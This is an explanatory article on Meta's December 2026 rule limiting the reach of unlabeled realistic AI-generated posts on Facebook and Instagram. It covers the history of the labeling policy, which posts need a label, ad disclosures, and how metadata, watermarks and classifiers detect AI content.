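# Facebook's December 2026 rules on labeling AI-generated content and limiting the reach of unlabeled posts

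## How Facebook came to penalize unlabeled AI content

Since 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has put labels on posts to tell viewers that AI made the picture, video or sound in them. It also requires users to add the label themselves to some kinds of post. On 2 December 2026, Facebook and Instagram stopped recommending realistic AI-generated content that its creator has not labeled, and accounts that repeatedly omit the label can face restrictions on everything they post. "AI-generated content" here means images, video or audio that a generative AI system made wholly or largely, and it is realistic if a viewer or listener could mistake it for a real photograph or recording. *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, but *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without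 labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) describes it as rolling out, so it may not have reached every user on the same day.

Meta announced the rule in a post titled "Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content", with separate versions for Facebook and Instagram creators that share the same core. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when Meta detects undisclosed AI content, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can then declare the AI use or ask Meta to review its finding. The Facebook version also renames the label for Pages that feature an AI-generated person. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that both apps still allow realistic AI-generated posts if they carry the label. According to Sunnetci, the company stressed that the label would not in itself reduce a post's visibility.

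### How a post reaches people, and what a label is

A Facebook post's reach is the number of people who see it. Friends and followers of the account may see the post in their Feed, the scrolling list of posts on the app's home screen, and can share it with their own friends. Facebook's ranking systems can also recommend it to people who do not follow the account, either in Feed or in Reels, the stream of short videos.

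The new rule works on recommendations. Torres (2026), in *Instagram and Facebook Will Penalize Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, compares an account that loses them to a store that has dropped out of the mall's directory: loyal customers still find it, but new visitors are much less likely to. On Instagram, Faisal (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content*, reports, an unlabeled post disappears from the Explore page and from the suggestions in Reels and Feed but stays visible to the account's followers. How much this hurts depends on where an account's viewers come from. Someone who posts for a circle of friends would hardly notice, while a Page that lives on viral videos could lose most of its audience. (A Page is Facebook's public profile for a business, a news outlet, a public figure or anyone else who wants followers rather than friends.)

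An AI label is a notice on a post, usually a couple of words near the account's name, that tells viewers about the use of AI. Tapping it opens a short explanation. The creator can declare the AI use, which is called self-disclosure, or Meta's software can find a signal in the file and add the label itself. Up to 2026, that signal was mostly provenance metadata, which is information stored with a file about how it was made. Many AI image generators and photo editors write this metadata automatically.

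For most of this history, labeling a post had little to do with its reach. Facebook could recommend an AI-generated post to millions of people whether or not it had a label.

### From removing fakes to labeling them

Facebook's first rule on AI-generated content, introduced in January 2020, provided for removal rather than labels. Under this manipulated media policy, the company removed a video only if AI had produced or altered it and it would mislead an average viewer into thinking that someone had said words they never said. The policy did not cover crude edits made with ordinary software or AI fakes that showed a person doing something they had not done.

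Both limits applied to a video of President Joe Biden. In October 2022, Biden and his granddaughter exchanged "I Voted" stickers. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip that looped one moment of the footage so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. Another user reported it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), an automated system dismissed the report, a human reviewer upheld that decision, and the case went on appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to give binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding advice on policy.

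In February 2024 the Board agreed that the clip did not break the rule, because nobody had used AI to alter it and it did not show Biden saying anything he hadn't said. But the Board thought the rule made little sense. It advised Meta to label misleading altered media instead of removing it, and to label every identical copy across its apps. The advice followed from the Board's view, restated in the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict what others may post. A label is much less restrictive than removal because it leaves the post up and adds information.

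Meta was already moving in the same direction. The day after the Board's decision, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, set out a plan to label AI-generated images made with other companies' tools. Meta would recognize them by invisible markers that the industry was beginning to add, such as metadata and watermarks (signals hidden in the image itself). Meta already labeled images from its own generator "Imagined with AI". Few video and audio tools added markers that Meta could read, so the plan required people to declare realistic video or audio that they had digitally created or altered. Meta said it might penalize those who did not, nearly three years before the December 2026 rule.

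The justification has barely changed either. Clegg wrote that people want to know "where the boundary lies" between human and synthetic content (quoted in WHYY, *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*). In December 2026, Instagram said that when people come across content that seems real, "they want to know whether it was made with AI" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

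In April 2024 Meta accepted the Board's advice and announced that it would begin labeling in May. From July, it would stop removing videos solely because they broke the 2020 policy. It would still remove fakes that broke other rules, such as those on bullying or voter interference.

### The dispute over "Made with AI"

The label that appeared in May 2024 read "Made with AI". Photographers were soon finding it on pictures they had taken with a camera.

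The cause was metadata that programs such as Adobe Photoshop write into a file when someone uses one of their AI tools. Meta's systems applied the label based on that metadata, regardless of how much of the picture the tool had changed. Someone who had retouched a small patch of a real photograph could get the same "Made with AI" label as someone who had generated the whole image from a prompt. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) called the label "broad, heavy-handed, and often inaccurate" and noted that several Photoshop tools would trigger it even when AI had left 99 percent or more of the image unchanged. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media, Meta acknowledged that the label had been applied to content with minor AI edits and had surprised many creators (Partnership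 on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*).

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info". Meta still relied on the same kind of signals, so the photographers' pictures continued to get a label. The new wording was accurate for both lightly retouched portraits and wholly generated ones, whereas "Made with AI" was false for the retouched ones. But viewers could not tell which kind of picture they were looking at without tapping the label.

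In September, Meta tried to restore the distinction between generated and edited content, saying that labels should "better reflect the extent of AI used in content". The label stayed on the post if signals in the file indicated that AI had created the image, but moved into the post's menu, where viewers had to look for it, if they indicated only that AI had modified the image. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) welcomed the change as less punishing for people who use an AI feature in Photoshop or Lightroom to adjust a real photo. Meta's help page on identifying AI content still described this arrangement in April 2026.

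Few Facebook users interact with an AI label even when it is in plain sight, so a notice inside a menu probably informs almost nobody. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook whose "AI info" label was seen by at least one person. Those labels received over 380 billion views, but users interacted with them, such as by tapping to learn more, only about 26 million times, or roughly once every 15,000 views. The rate was lower still on Instagram, with some 60 million interactions and more than a trillion views. These totals cover only labeled posts, so they don't show how many AI-generated posts had no label.

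### "AI info" and "AI content"

Accounts of the December 2026 rule differ on the label's name. EconoTimes calls it "AI content", but for most of the year reporters and Meta itself had called it "AI info".

Much of the confusion arose because Meta used the names "AI info" and "AI content" at the same time for a while. In April 2026, Meta's help page said "AI info" went on posts in which Meta had detected signals from other companies' tools or whose creators had declared the AI use. "AI content" went on posts made with Meta's own AI tools, in effect replacing "Imagined with AI". When Instagram introduced an optional label for whole accounts in May, it said the new label built on "our existing 'AI info' labels", in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* also called the tag on posts "AI info", and Android Central's *Is it AI?*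 still used that name on 31 August. By 2 December, realistic posts needed the "AI content" label to stay eligible for recommendation.

Meta was probably using "AI content" alongside "AI info" by April 2026, as a label for the output of its own tools. "AI content" then probably replaced "AI info" as the general label for ordinary posts between the end of August and the beginning of December. Meta may have made the switch with the announcement.

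On an ordinary post in December 2026, the "AI content" label therefore seems to cover everything that used to be split between two labels: content that the creator declared as AI-generated, content in which Meta detected a signal of AI use, and content made with Meta's tools. As of August 2026, Meta still used "AI info" for ad images that generative AI had created or significantly edited, according to its help page on advertising. The rules for ads are separate from those for unpaid posts.

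Neither wording is a warning that a post is false. Meta has two other labels for that, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", reserved for digitally created or altered media that carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them, after a human review, and the Oversight Board found that they did so too rarely for the labels to be of much use.

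### A duty that creators could ignore

In June 2024, more than two years before the new rule, Instagram already required users to label realistic AI-generated video and audio before sharing it, according to its help page. Images were exempt until December 2026 and got a label only if Meta's systems detected the AI or the creator volunteered it. Hutchinson therefore overstates the earlier rule in writing that Instagram required labels on any content made with AI.

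Creators had to declare AI use in video and audio, and Meta had almost no way to tell when they did not. The Oversight Board's 2026 ruling reported that Meta could still automatically identify and label only static images. A video got the standard label if the person posting it disclosed the AI use or if the case reached Meta's content policy team.

The case behind that ruling began on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, when a Facebook Page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of smoking, shattered buildings. Text over the video presented the scene as live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The user behind the post was in the Philippines. Agence France-Presse fact-checkers found that a nearly identical video, apparently first posted on TikTok, was AI-generated. Six Facebook users reported the post, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human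 review. A classifier (a model trained to sort content) sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. The video drew more than 700,000 views on a Page with 161,000 followers, so many of the views probably came from shares and recommendations.

The video never carried an AI label. Meta's software could not add one to a video, and the Board said that a user posing as a news outlet would not have disclosed the use of AI. Meta investigated the accounts behind the Page only after the Board asked about them. It then disabled three of the accounts, and the Page and the video were also removed. Until then, the Page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, one of Facebook's payment programs for creators.

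The Board ruled in March 2026 that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. It also found that people who ignored the duty to disclose usually faced no consequences. Meta mentioned possible penalties in its public rules but did not describe them. It told the Board that it imposed them only when a case of repeated failure was escalated to its staff, and that they could affect the distribution of a user's content or temporarily suspend some account features. The Board asked Meta to publish the penalties and the criteria for applying them, and concluded that a system so dependent on self-disclosure could not cope with the volume of AI-generated content.

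Creators who wanted views therefore risked little by leaving the label off. According to Sunnetci, Instagram acknowledged in December 2026 that some creators fail to disclose AI use and that automated detection cannot identify every AI-generated post. Meta had tried a remedy that summer. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that from 31 August, Instagram stopped recommending profiles that featured an AI-generated person without a label. The December rule extends this penalty to individual posts, adds still images to the labeling requirement, and covers Facebook as well.

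Meta's rule partly meets the Board's request for a published penalty. Some Board members had wanted Meta to demote deceptive AI-generated content or remove it from recommendations at dangerous moments such as wars, in addition to labeling it "High Risk AI". Meta's rule limits reach only where the label is missing. The Haifa video would therefore have stayed eligible for recommendation if it had carried an "AI content" label, or if Meta had not detected that it was AI-generated.

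## Which posts need an AI label

A post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads needs an AI label if it contains AI-generated content that someone could mistake for a real photograph or recording. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* quotes Instagram's test for pictures as whether a person "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", and EconoTimes reports the same test for video and audio. Meta exempts clearly stylized work, such as cartoons, and posts with only minor AI edits.

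This test does not depend on the creator's intentions. A travel blogger has to label a realistic AI picture of a beach that does not exist, even if the caption gives no location. A charity also has to label a realistic AI picture that illustrates a true story. Mentioning AI in the caption is probably not enough, because Meta restricts posts that lack the label itself.

### From video and sound to still images

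Before December 2026, the duty to label covered only video and audio. On its earlier help page, Meta gave four examples of content that needed a label:

- a lifelike video of a crowd strolling through an open-air market
- a recorded conversation between two speakers
- a song whose vocals come from an AI tool
- a reel with a realistic AI narrator

It also gave two examples that needed no label. One was a video of a landscape in a cartoon-like style. The other was an image of a person riding a bull, which was exempt because it was an image, no matter how convincing it looked.

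This exemption made some sense in 2024, when Meta expected its software to recognize AI images by the markers in their files. The December rule also requires people to label photorealistic AI still images, so Meta no longer relies on its software alone. Its apps can still add the label automatically when they detect signs of AI. The bull rider picture now needs a label if AI made it and it looks like a photograph. KBY Technologies tells people who post pictures that a product shot, a portrait or a scene that never existed can all fall under the rule.

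In another respect, the new test looks narrower than the old one. The old rule required a label on realistic video and audio that someone had "digitally created, modified or altered, including with AI", so it also covered fakes made without AI. For example, a video of a realistic explosion that an artist made by hand in 3D software needed a label. The December penalty doesn't seem to apply to that video, because Meta has tied the penalty to AI-generated content.

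### Minor edits and stylized work

According to KBY Technologies, Meta's examples of minor edits are beauty filters, background blur and color correction. An older Instagram help page also exempted video with only minor resizing and cropping. Meta's related policy, *Misinformation*, describes cropping or shortening content for artistic reasons, or adding music to it, as often benign.

Most of these edits don't change who is in the scene, where they are, or what they are doing. Beauty filters, however, can reshape a face, and a viewer may well take the result for the person's real appearance, which is the kind of mistake the label is supposed to prevent. Meta still exempts these filters. Millions of people use them, and a label on every filtered selfie would tell viewers very little.

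Creators don't have to label exempt posts, but Meta's software may still flag them. A picture that a photographer has only color-corrected is exempt, for example, but the editing program may leave a signal in the file that gets the picture flagged.

Meta's examples of exempt stylized work are cartoons and animation. Lacsina, in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*, adds "other clearly stylised artwork", citing the technology site TechCrunch. An AI imitation of a watercolor is therefore exempt if it looks like a painting. A picture that only hints at a style, such as a portrait with slightly too-smooth skin and dramatic light, probably isn't exempt, since many real photographs look like that.

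### Six posts put to the test

Meta's examples directly cover some ordinary cases. For others, the answer depends on how broadly one reads an example. The table below marks an answer as "inference" if Meta has not given it.

| Post | Does it need a label? | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A photorealistic street scene that AI invented | Yes | Meta's own example for video (the outdoor market); for a still image, it follows from the December extension |
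| A real portrait with an AI-generated background | Probably | Inference |
| An old family photograph restored with AI | Depends on how much the AI invented | Inference |
| Real footage with a cloned voice over it | Yes | Meta's own example of a realistic AI voiceover |
| A photorealistic animal doing something impossible | Unclear, but a label is the safer choice | Inference |
| An animated drama about talking fruit | No, at least for the pictures | Meta exempts animation; Harrison Dupré applies this to the fruit |

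A cloned voice is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice. Meta's example does not mention cloning, but a voice that sounds like someone the listener knows is at least as easy to mistake for a real recording as an anonymous narrator's. Using the voice over real pictures does not change this, and may make the voice more believable.

Whether the portrait needs a label is less clear. Meta exempts blurring a background, but its reported examples of minor edits don't include replacing one. In its rules for advertisements, Meta gives background generation as an example of a significant edit. If its staff apply the same standard to ordinary posts, the portrait needs a label. YouTube has a similar but more precise disclosure rule. Google's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a help page for YouTube creators, defines minor edits as mainly aesthetic changes that could not mislead the viewer about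 what happened. By that definition, replacing a messy kitchen with a plain gray backdrop is minor, but replacing it with a tropical beach is not, because the beach implies a trip that the person never took. Meta might still want a label on both, since a viewer could mistake the gray backdrop for a real one.

Restoring an old photo by removing scratches or bringing back faded color is close to the color correction that Meta exempts. But if a face in the original is only a small blur, the software has to invent the eyes and mouth, and the result can be a convincing photograph of a face that no one had. Adding color to a black-and-white picture falls between these two cases, because the software guesses the color of a dress but doesn't change its shape. Some tools also animate old photos, for example by making a great-grandmother turn her head and smile. Such a clip is a realistic video of something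 that never happened, and it would have needed a label even under the old duty.

A photorealistic picture of a horse playing the violin is not stylized, so Meta's exemption for cartoons does not obviously cover it. But the picture may not meet Meta's test for labeling, because nobody could reasonably believe that a horse plays the violin. Google considers subject as well as style. It counts someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world as unrealistic, so the creator does not have to disclose the AI. Meta's bull rider example does not settle the question, because Meta exempted it for being an image, not for being implausible. In practice, animals doing something merely unlikely cause more difficulty than violin-playing horses. For example, a post showing a dog opening a refrigerator and taking out a sausage needs a label because viewers could easily believe it.

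Harrison Dupré gives AI-animated dramas about "cruel and messy fruits" as an example of obviously unreal content that Instagram will leave alone. The pictures are clearly unreal, but the voices are harder to classify. In Meta's earlier examples, a song with AI-generated vocals needed a label whatever its video showed. If Meta still judges the soundtrack separately, a cartoon strawberry with a convincing human voice could need a label even though a silent one would not. Meta seems unlikely to intend this, since viewers of a cartoon don't expect a recording of a real conversation, but its examples don't rule it out.

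### What "realistic" and "minor" leave open

KBY Technologies calls both "minor edits" and "reasonably mistake" judgment calls and expects disputes over the wording within weeks.

Which posts need a label depends heavily on who would have to mistake them for real. A professional photographer may notice that the shadows in a picture are wrong, while someone scrolling quickly on a small screen sees an ordinary photograph. The word "reasonably" suggests an average viewer, but Facebook's actual viewers may be easier to fool than this imagined average. In February 2025, Social Media Today described AI-generated posts that drew heavy engagement on Facebook from many users who seemed unaware that AI had made them. Many more posts would need a label if Meta judged realism by what such users believe rather than by what a careful viewer would notice.

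"Minor" could refer to the size of an edit or to its effect. Erasing one person from the edge of a group photograph may alter only a small part of the picture, but it changes who appears to have been there. That would be a significant edit under Google's definition. Meta's three examples fit either reading, so a creator who removes a stranger from a holiday picture cannot be sure whether it needs a label. KBY Technologies sensibly tells its readers to label images they have "substantially edited" with AI, but that wording is ambiguous in the same way.

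Meta's decisions have not always matched its written rules. The Haifa video of June 2025 showed realistic war damage, and the old labeling duty covered realistic video. Yet when the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta told it that the post did not require an AI label. Meta may have been thinking only of its stronger "High Risk" labels, or it may have read the duty more narrowly than its help page suggested. Either way, a creator who followed the help page would have labeled the video.

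The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* recommended gathering the rules on AI-generated content into a separate Community Standard (one of Meta's public rules on what people may post). It would cover labels, self-disclosure and the preservation of information about a file's origin. Meta's existing misinformation standard mentioned the duty to disclose in a single sentence, among rules on vaccines, violence and voting. The December announcement gives creators a clearer test and more examples, but it explains "minor" mostly by example.

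A creator who is unsure can add the label, which Meta says does not reduce reach. Labeling may have other drawbacks, though. A portrait photographer who labels every retouched picture to be safe voluntarily brings back the problem that photographers protested in 2024.

### Content outside the rule

The rule puts no limit on how much AI-generated content an account may post. A Page can still publish fifty AI cartoons a day without labels, or fifty realistic AI scenes a day if it labels them. Much "AI slop", the common term for cheap, mass-produced AI content, is either openly cartoonish or could carry a label without losing its appeal. When Instagram acted in August 2026 against unlabeled profiles featuring AI-generated people, Bell (2026) noted in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the app was not cracking down on other kinds of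 slop. Facebook's December rule goes further because it also covers unlabeled realistic posts from accounts that feature no AI-generated person.

The labeling rule covers images, video and audio, but not text. Someone can post a chatbot's story about a lost dog as their own experience without an AI label, but if they add a photorealistic AI picture of the dog, the picture needs one. A real photograph with a false caption, such as an old picture of one war presented as news from another, doesn't need an AI label, although it may mislead people more than many AI images do.

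### A label does not excuse a post that breaks other rules

Meta uses different criteria for labeling posts and removing them. As Lacsina notes, the company does not remove posts just because AI made them. Its misinformation policy calls for removing false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, as well as false information about when, where or how to vote, whether or not AI generated the content. Meta must therefore remove a realistic AI video of an election official announcing the wrong polling date, even if the video has an AI label. If the video instead shows the official giving a routine speech that he never gave, Meta may require only a label, provided that the video breaks no other rule.

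In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková starts with a case of AI-fabricated health disinformation that circulated on Facebook in Czechia, then traces Meta's move from removal to labeling through successive versions of its rules. She argues that the change also shifts responsibility to users, who have to judge the content themselves. Her argument fits the case of a fake medical report, where viewers learn from the label that AI made the video but not whether its advice is dangerous.

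The separation works only if Meta also enforces its removal rules, and the magazine Futurism has found serious failures there. According to Harrison Dupré, Futurism's recent reviews showed that Meta had consistently failed to remove realistic AI videos depicting physical child abuse and the sexual abuse of teenagers and young women. In one report, Futurism described Meta as refusing to take down AI-generated videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately, even when users reported them. Harrison Dupré also cites Meta employees who told *The Guardian* that the company's push toward automated moderation had been a "mess". Meta disputed their account and argued that its AI had been helpful. In that reply, which concerned moderation in general, Meta did not explain why the videos Futurism found were still online.

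Under the new labeling rule, Meta would at most stop recommending such a video, and only if it recognized the video as unlabeled AI content. The uploader could end that restriction by adding a label. Facebook's rules on abuse, which the announcement did not change, determine whether the video is allowed on Facebook at all.

### Labels on advertisements

Advertisements have a separate labeling system that is in some ways stricter. Meta (2025) says that in 2024 it began labeling ads that advertisers had created or significantly edited with Meta's generative AI tools. Social Media Today noted in February 2025 that the company did not define "significant". Meta did say that it would not label an ad if its tools had made no significant edits and the ad contained no photorealistic human.

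Meta's later help page on ads partly clarifies the definition. Generating a whole image or a new background counts as significant, while resizing and color correction are minor. The label also covers ad images created or edited with other companies' AI tools. *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta updated the tags in July 2026 to give people more information about which ads include AI-generated elements, whether the elements come from Meta's tools or external ones.

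Whether an ad needs a label depends on how much of the image AI produced, with no general exemption for content that looks unreal. A cartoon tiger that AI drew for a cereal company can therefore appear without a label in an unpaid post but should get one when the company pays to show it as an ad. Viewers may not notice the difference, because Meta puts the "AI info" label for ads on the "About this ad" screen, which people reach through the three-dot menu in the corner, and only sometimes beside the word "Sponsored" at the top.

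Advertisers must disclose AI-created or AI-edited images, video and audio in ads about elections, politics or social issues. When Meta announced this requirement in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that advertisers would not have to disclose resizing or sharpening an image, that Facebook's public ad library would record the use of AI, and that Meta would remove content that broke the rule. Meta can also reject an ad if its realistic altered media creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Meta can therefore take down a paid ad if a campaign hides its use of AI, but if the campaign posted the same video unpaid on its Page without a label, the video would stay up for followers and Facebook would only stop recommending it.

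## How Facebook detects undisclosed AI content

Facebook can stop recommending an unlabeled AI post only after Meta has detected the AI, so the rule does not automatically restrict every such post, as EconoTimes points out. If two people post equally convincing, unlabeled AI pictures of the same invented street, Facebook may keep recommending one of them because Meta's software found no sign of AI in the file.

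Meta has to decide whether AI made a post and whether a viewer could mistake it for real. The available technology mostly helps with the first decision. An image generator can leave the same mark in a cartoon, which needs no label, as in a fake news photograph, which needs one. Meta has said little about how it judges realism, but Facebook has so many posts that software probably makes most of these decisions too.

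Software can check whether AI made a picture by looking for a mark that the AI tool left behind or by estimating the answer from the picture itself. NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers these approaches separately in its report on synthetic content, with watermarks and metadata in one part and automated detection in another. A mark is strong evidence, but it exists only if the company behind the AI tool chose to add it. Software can make an estimate without that company's help, but the estimate can be wrong for any picture, including an ordinary holiday photo.

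### Provenance metadata

Meta reads provenance metadata in two formats, C2PA and IPTC. C2PA is an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It lets a program attach a signed record to a file, and many products show that record to users as "Content Credentials".

When someone generates a picture with a tool that supports C2PA, the tool writes a few statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and that a generative model created it. The tool then calculates a hash of the picture's data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Finally, it signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

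When a platform receives the picture, its software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the picture since the tool signed it. The software also uses the certificate to check the signature, and checks whether the platform trusts the certificate's issuer. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one. The file can then show, for example, that one tool generated the picture and another brightened it.

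A valid signature shows who made a statement about the picture and that nobody has altered the statement since, but not that the statement is true or complete. If an editing program describes every use of its AI tools in the same way, a platform can't tell from a valid record whether someone removed a speck of dust or added an invented face.

The IPTC format is much simpler. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body, maintains the metadata fields in which photographers and agencies store captions, credits and copyright notices. One field, Digital Source Type, takes its value from a fixed list. "digitalCapture" means a camera took the picture, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a generative model made it, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means someone used such a model to change part of it. A platform only has to read the value, but the field has no signature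 of its own, so the platform cannot detect whether someone has changed it.

Since September 2024, Meta has treated AI-created and AI-modified pictures differently. This only works if other companies' tools mark each file correctly, which Meta has limited control over. When photographers complained about the "Made with AI" label in 2024, Instagram head Adam Mosseri replied that "we're just respecting the file's mark", according to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*.

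Metadata also gets lost easily. Many programs drop it when they convert or resize a file, often without the user knowing. When Meta announced its labeling plan in 2024, IPTC welcomed it but warned that people can strip both kinds of metadata, intentionally or by accident. IPTC added that uploading pictures to Facebook and other social networks is one of the main ways they lose their metadata, and said it hoped Meta would stop removing it. An AI picture that has already passed through a few apps may therefore reach Facebook with no record of how it was made. Most family photographs never had such a record either, so Meta can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

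Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, who work at Meta, warn in *Provenance Without Surveillance* (2026) that keeping all the metadata and showing it to everyone can expose a person's identity, device or way of working. They note that the risk depends on how the picture was made. An AI-assisted edit may start from a private photograph, so it raises different concerns from a wholly synthetic picture made without any input from the user.

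### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal embedded in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a program drops the metadata. In public discussion, people often use the word more loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compares what policymakers say about watermarking with what the techniques can do, and the demand for detection it describes also extends to metadata tags.

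Engineers commonly build a watermark by training two neural networks together. One of them, the embedder, receives a picture and a message, which is a short string of ones and zeros, and returns the picture with very slight changes. The training software then damages the picture in ways that are common online, for example by cropping, brightening or compressing it. The other network, the decoder, receives the damaged picture and tries to recover the message. The training software scores each attempt with a formula such as:

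total error = visible change to the picture + λ × errors in the recovered message

It then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total and repeats this with many other pictures. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two aims. A higher λ makes the watermark survive rougher treatment but also makes it easier to notice. Researchers test the watermark by damaging the picture in several ways at once, such as changing its brightness, removing half of it and compressing it heavily.

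After training, the company behind an image generator can run the embedder on every picture before the user receives it. A platform with the matching decoder can then check every upload. The decoder returns a string of bits for any picture, even one without a watermark, so the platform has to count how many bits match the expected message.

Take an invented watermark with 64 bits. If each bit from an unmarked picture is like a coin toss, all 64 will match by chance about once in 18 quintillion pictures. Since damage can corrupt some of the bits in a genuine watermark, the platform might accept any picture with at least 56 matches, or up to eight errors. The probability that an unmarked picture passes is then

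P = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,8)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong. This comes to about one in 3.6 billion. A platform that checked a billion pictures a day would see a false match about twice a week. Real pictures don't produce perfectly random bits, so an actual system would probably make more mistakes than this. But a well-designed watermark can still be far less likely than a classifier to mistake a camera photo for AI output.

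The main weakness of watermark detection is its limited coverage. Many generators add no watermark, and a decoder trained for one company's watermark generally cannot read another's. For example, Google adds its SynthID watermark to images, video and audio from its AI models, but Meta can look for SynthID only if Google gives it access to a suitable detector. Watermarks can also fail after enough editing or compression. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta staff, lists imperfect robustness among the main challenges the company has met.

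Meta has developed its own invisible watermarks for video. Its *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) describes how they can help show which account first uploaded a video, whether AI made it, and what camera recorded it (such as Ray-Ban Meta glasses). The engineers present them as an alternative to metadata and to visible watermarks, which can distract viewers. Their work shows that Meta can watermark video on a large scale, but a video from another company's generator won't contain Meta's watermark unless that company agrees to add it.

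### Classifiers

A classifier can flag AI-generated pictures that carry no mark. Engineers train it on large collections of pictures known to be real or AI-generated, so that it learns to tell them apart by statistical traces, such as unusual textures or regular patterns in the fine detail. It gives each new picture a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the platform treats every picture that scores above a chosen threshold as AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more AI pictures but also flags more real photographs.

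Of these methods, only a classifier could catch a picture that never had a generator's marks or has lost them. Its reliability depends on how closely the picture resembles those in its training data. Early AI images had flaws that made them fairly easy to recognize, but newer generators have removed many of those flaws. A classifier that works well on last year's generators may do badly on one released last week, and its engineers may not notice until they have collected enough examples from the new generator.

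Compression makes detection harder on social media. Apps shrink pictures and videos by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice but that contains much of the evidence a classifier relies on. Viral videos often move between apps several times and may have little of that detail left. Engineers can make a classifier more robust by training it on compressed files, but it cannot recover the lost detail. Real photographs can also have some of the traces that a classifier associates with AI, because phones now automatically sharpen and smooth images and combine exposures.

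Classifier results are also hard to dispute. If Meta finds a C2PA record, it can tell the creator which program wrote the record, but a classifier score of 0.93 gives the creator nothing to check or correct.

### Which signals Meta uses

Meta confirms that it uses metadata for the December rule. According to KBY Technologies, Meta's policy page says detection depends on C2PA and IPTC metadata and that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio".

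Meta's use of watermarks is less clear. Hilbert and her coauthors reported in 2025 that Meta's labels relied on IPTC, C2PA and "known invisible watermarks". Meta probably still reads the watermarks, although KBY Technologies mentions only the metadata standards in its account of the policy page. It is also unclear whose watermarks count as "known".

Meta has not confirmed that it uses a classifier to decide whether a post needs an AI label, though it uses classifiers for other purposes on Facebook, such as sending the Haifa video to fact-checkers. In its announcement, as quoted by Hutchinson, Meta refers only to cases in which "we detect undisclosed AI-generated content that requires a label", which could describe any detection method.

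If Meta relies mainly on metadata, it will mostly catch people who are not trying to hide anything. A florist who makes a picture of a bouquet with a well-known AI tool and forgets the label will probably upload a file with its metadata intact. Someone who runs a network of fake news Pages has a strong reason to use tools that leave no metadata. KBY Technologies similarly says that the people most likely to fool viewers are the least likely to label their content. Harrison Dupré lists fake veterans and faith healers among the AI-generated content that already fills Meta's apps, and she calls effective enforcement "another question entirely".

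Video is a particular problem because Meta's software could label only still images, the Oversight Board noted in March 2026. Yet Meta counted more than 130 million labeled reels and over 330 million labeled posts on Facebook over 29 days in October 2024, with some items counted as both. Many of the labels on reels probably came from creators, or from still images that people had put into reels. Meta does not separate the labels its software added from those creators added, so the totals are of little use in judging how well detection works.

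It is unclear whether Meta has learned to detect AI video reliably since March. If it hasn't, the penalty will apply mainly to still images, and Facebook will still rely largely on users to label realistic video themselves.

In its ruling on the Haifa video, the Oversight Board asked for a penalty and also told Meta to invest in stronger detection tools, find better ways of applying the right label, and use provenance standards to give users details about the origin of media on a large scale. When the Board took up the appeal, Meta said in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that the video did not violate its misinformation policy, but acknowledged that it appeared to match one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated.

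Once a fact-checker has identified a fake picture or video, a platform can store its fingerprint, a compact description that lets software find other copies even if they contain no metadata or watermark. Fingerprinting doesn't help with a new fake that nobody has examined. European Commission (2026), a study of marking techniques, assesses signed records, plain metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting separately, then considers ways to combine them in layers. Combining them makes sense for Facebook because they fail in different circumstances. A watermark may survive the loss of metadata, and a fingerprint may match a copy whose watermark is too damaged to read.

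### The notice before posting

Meta also uses its detection to remind people of the label before they publish. KBY Technologies reports that Instagram and Edits, Meta's video-editing app, show a notice when they find signs of AI in a file. The creator can tap the notice to see which signals the app found and, if available, which tool added them. Someone who did not know that their photo editor had used AI can then add the label or go back to an earlier version of the picture.

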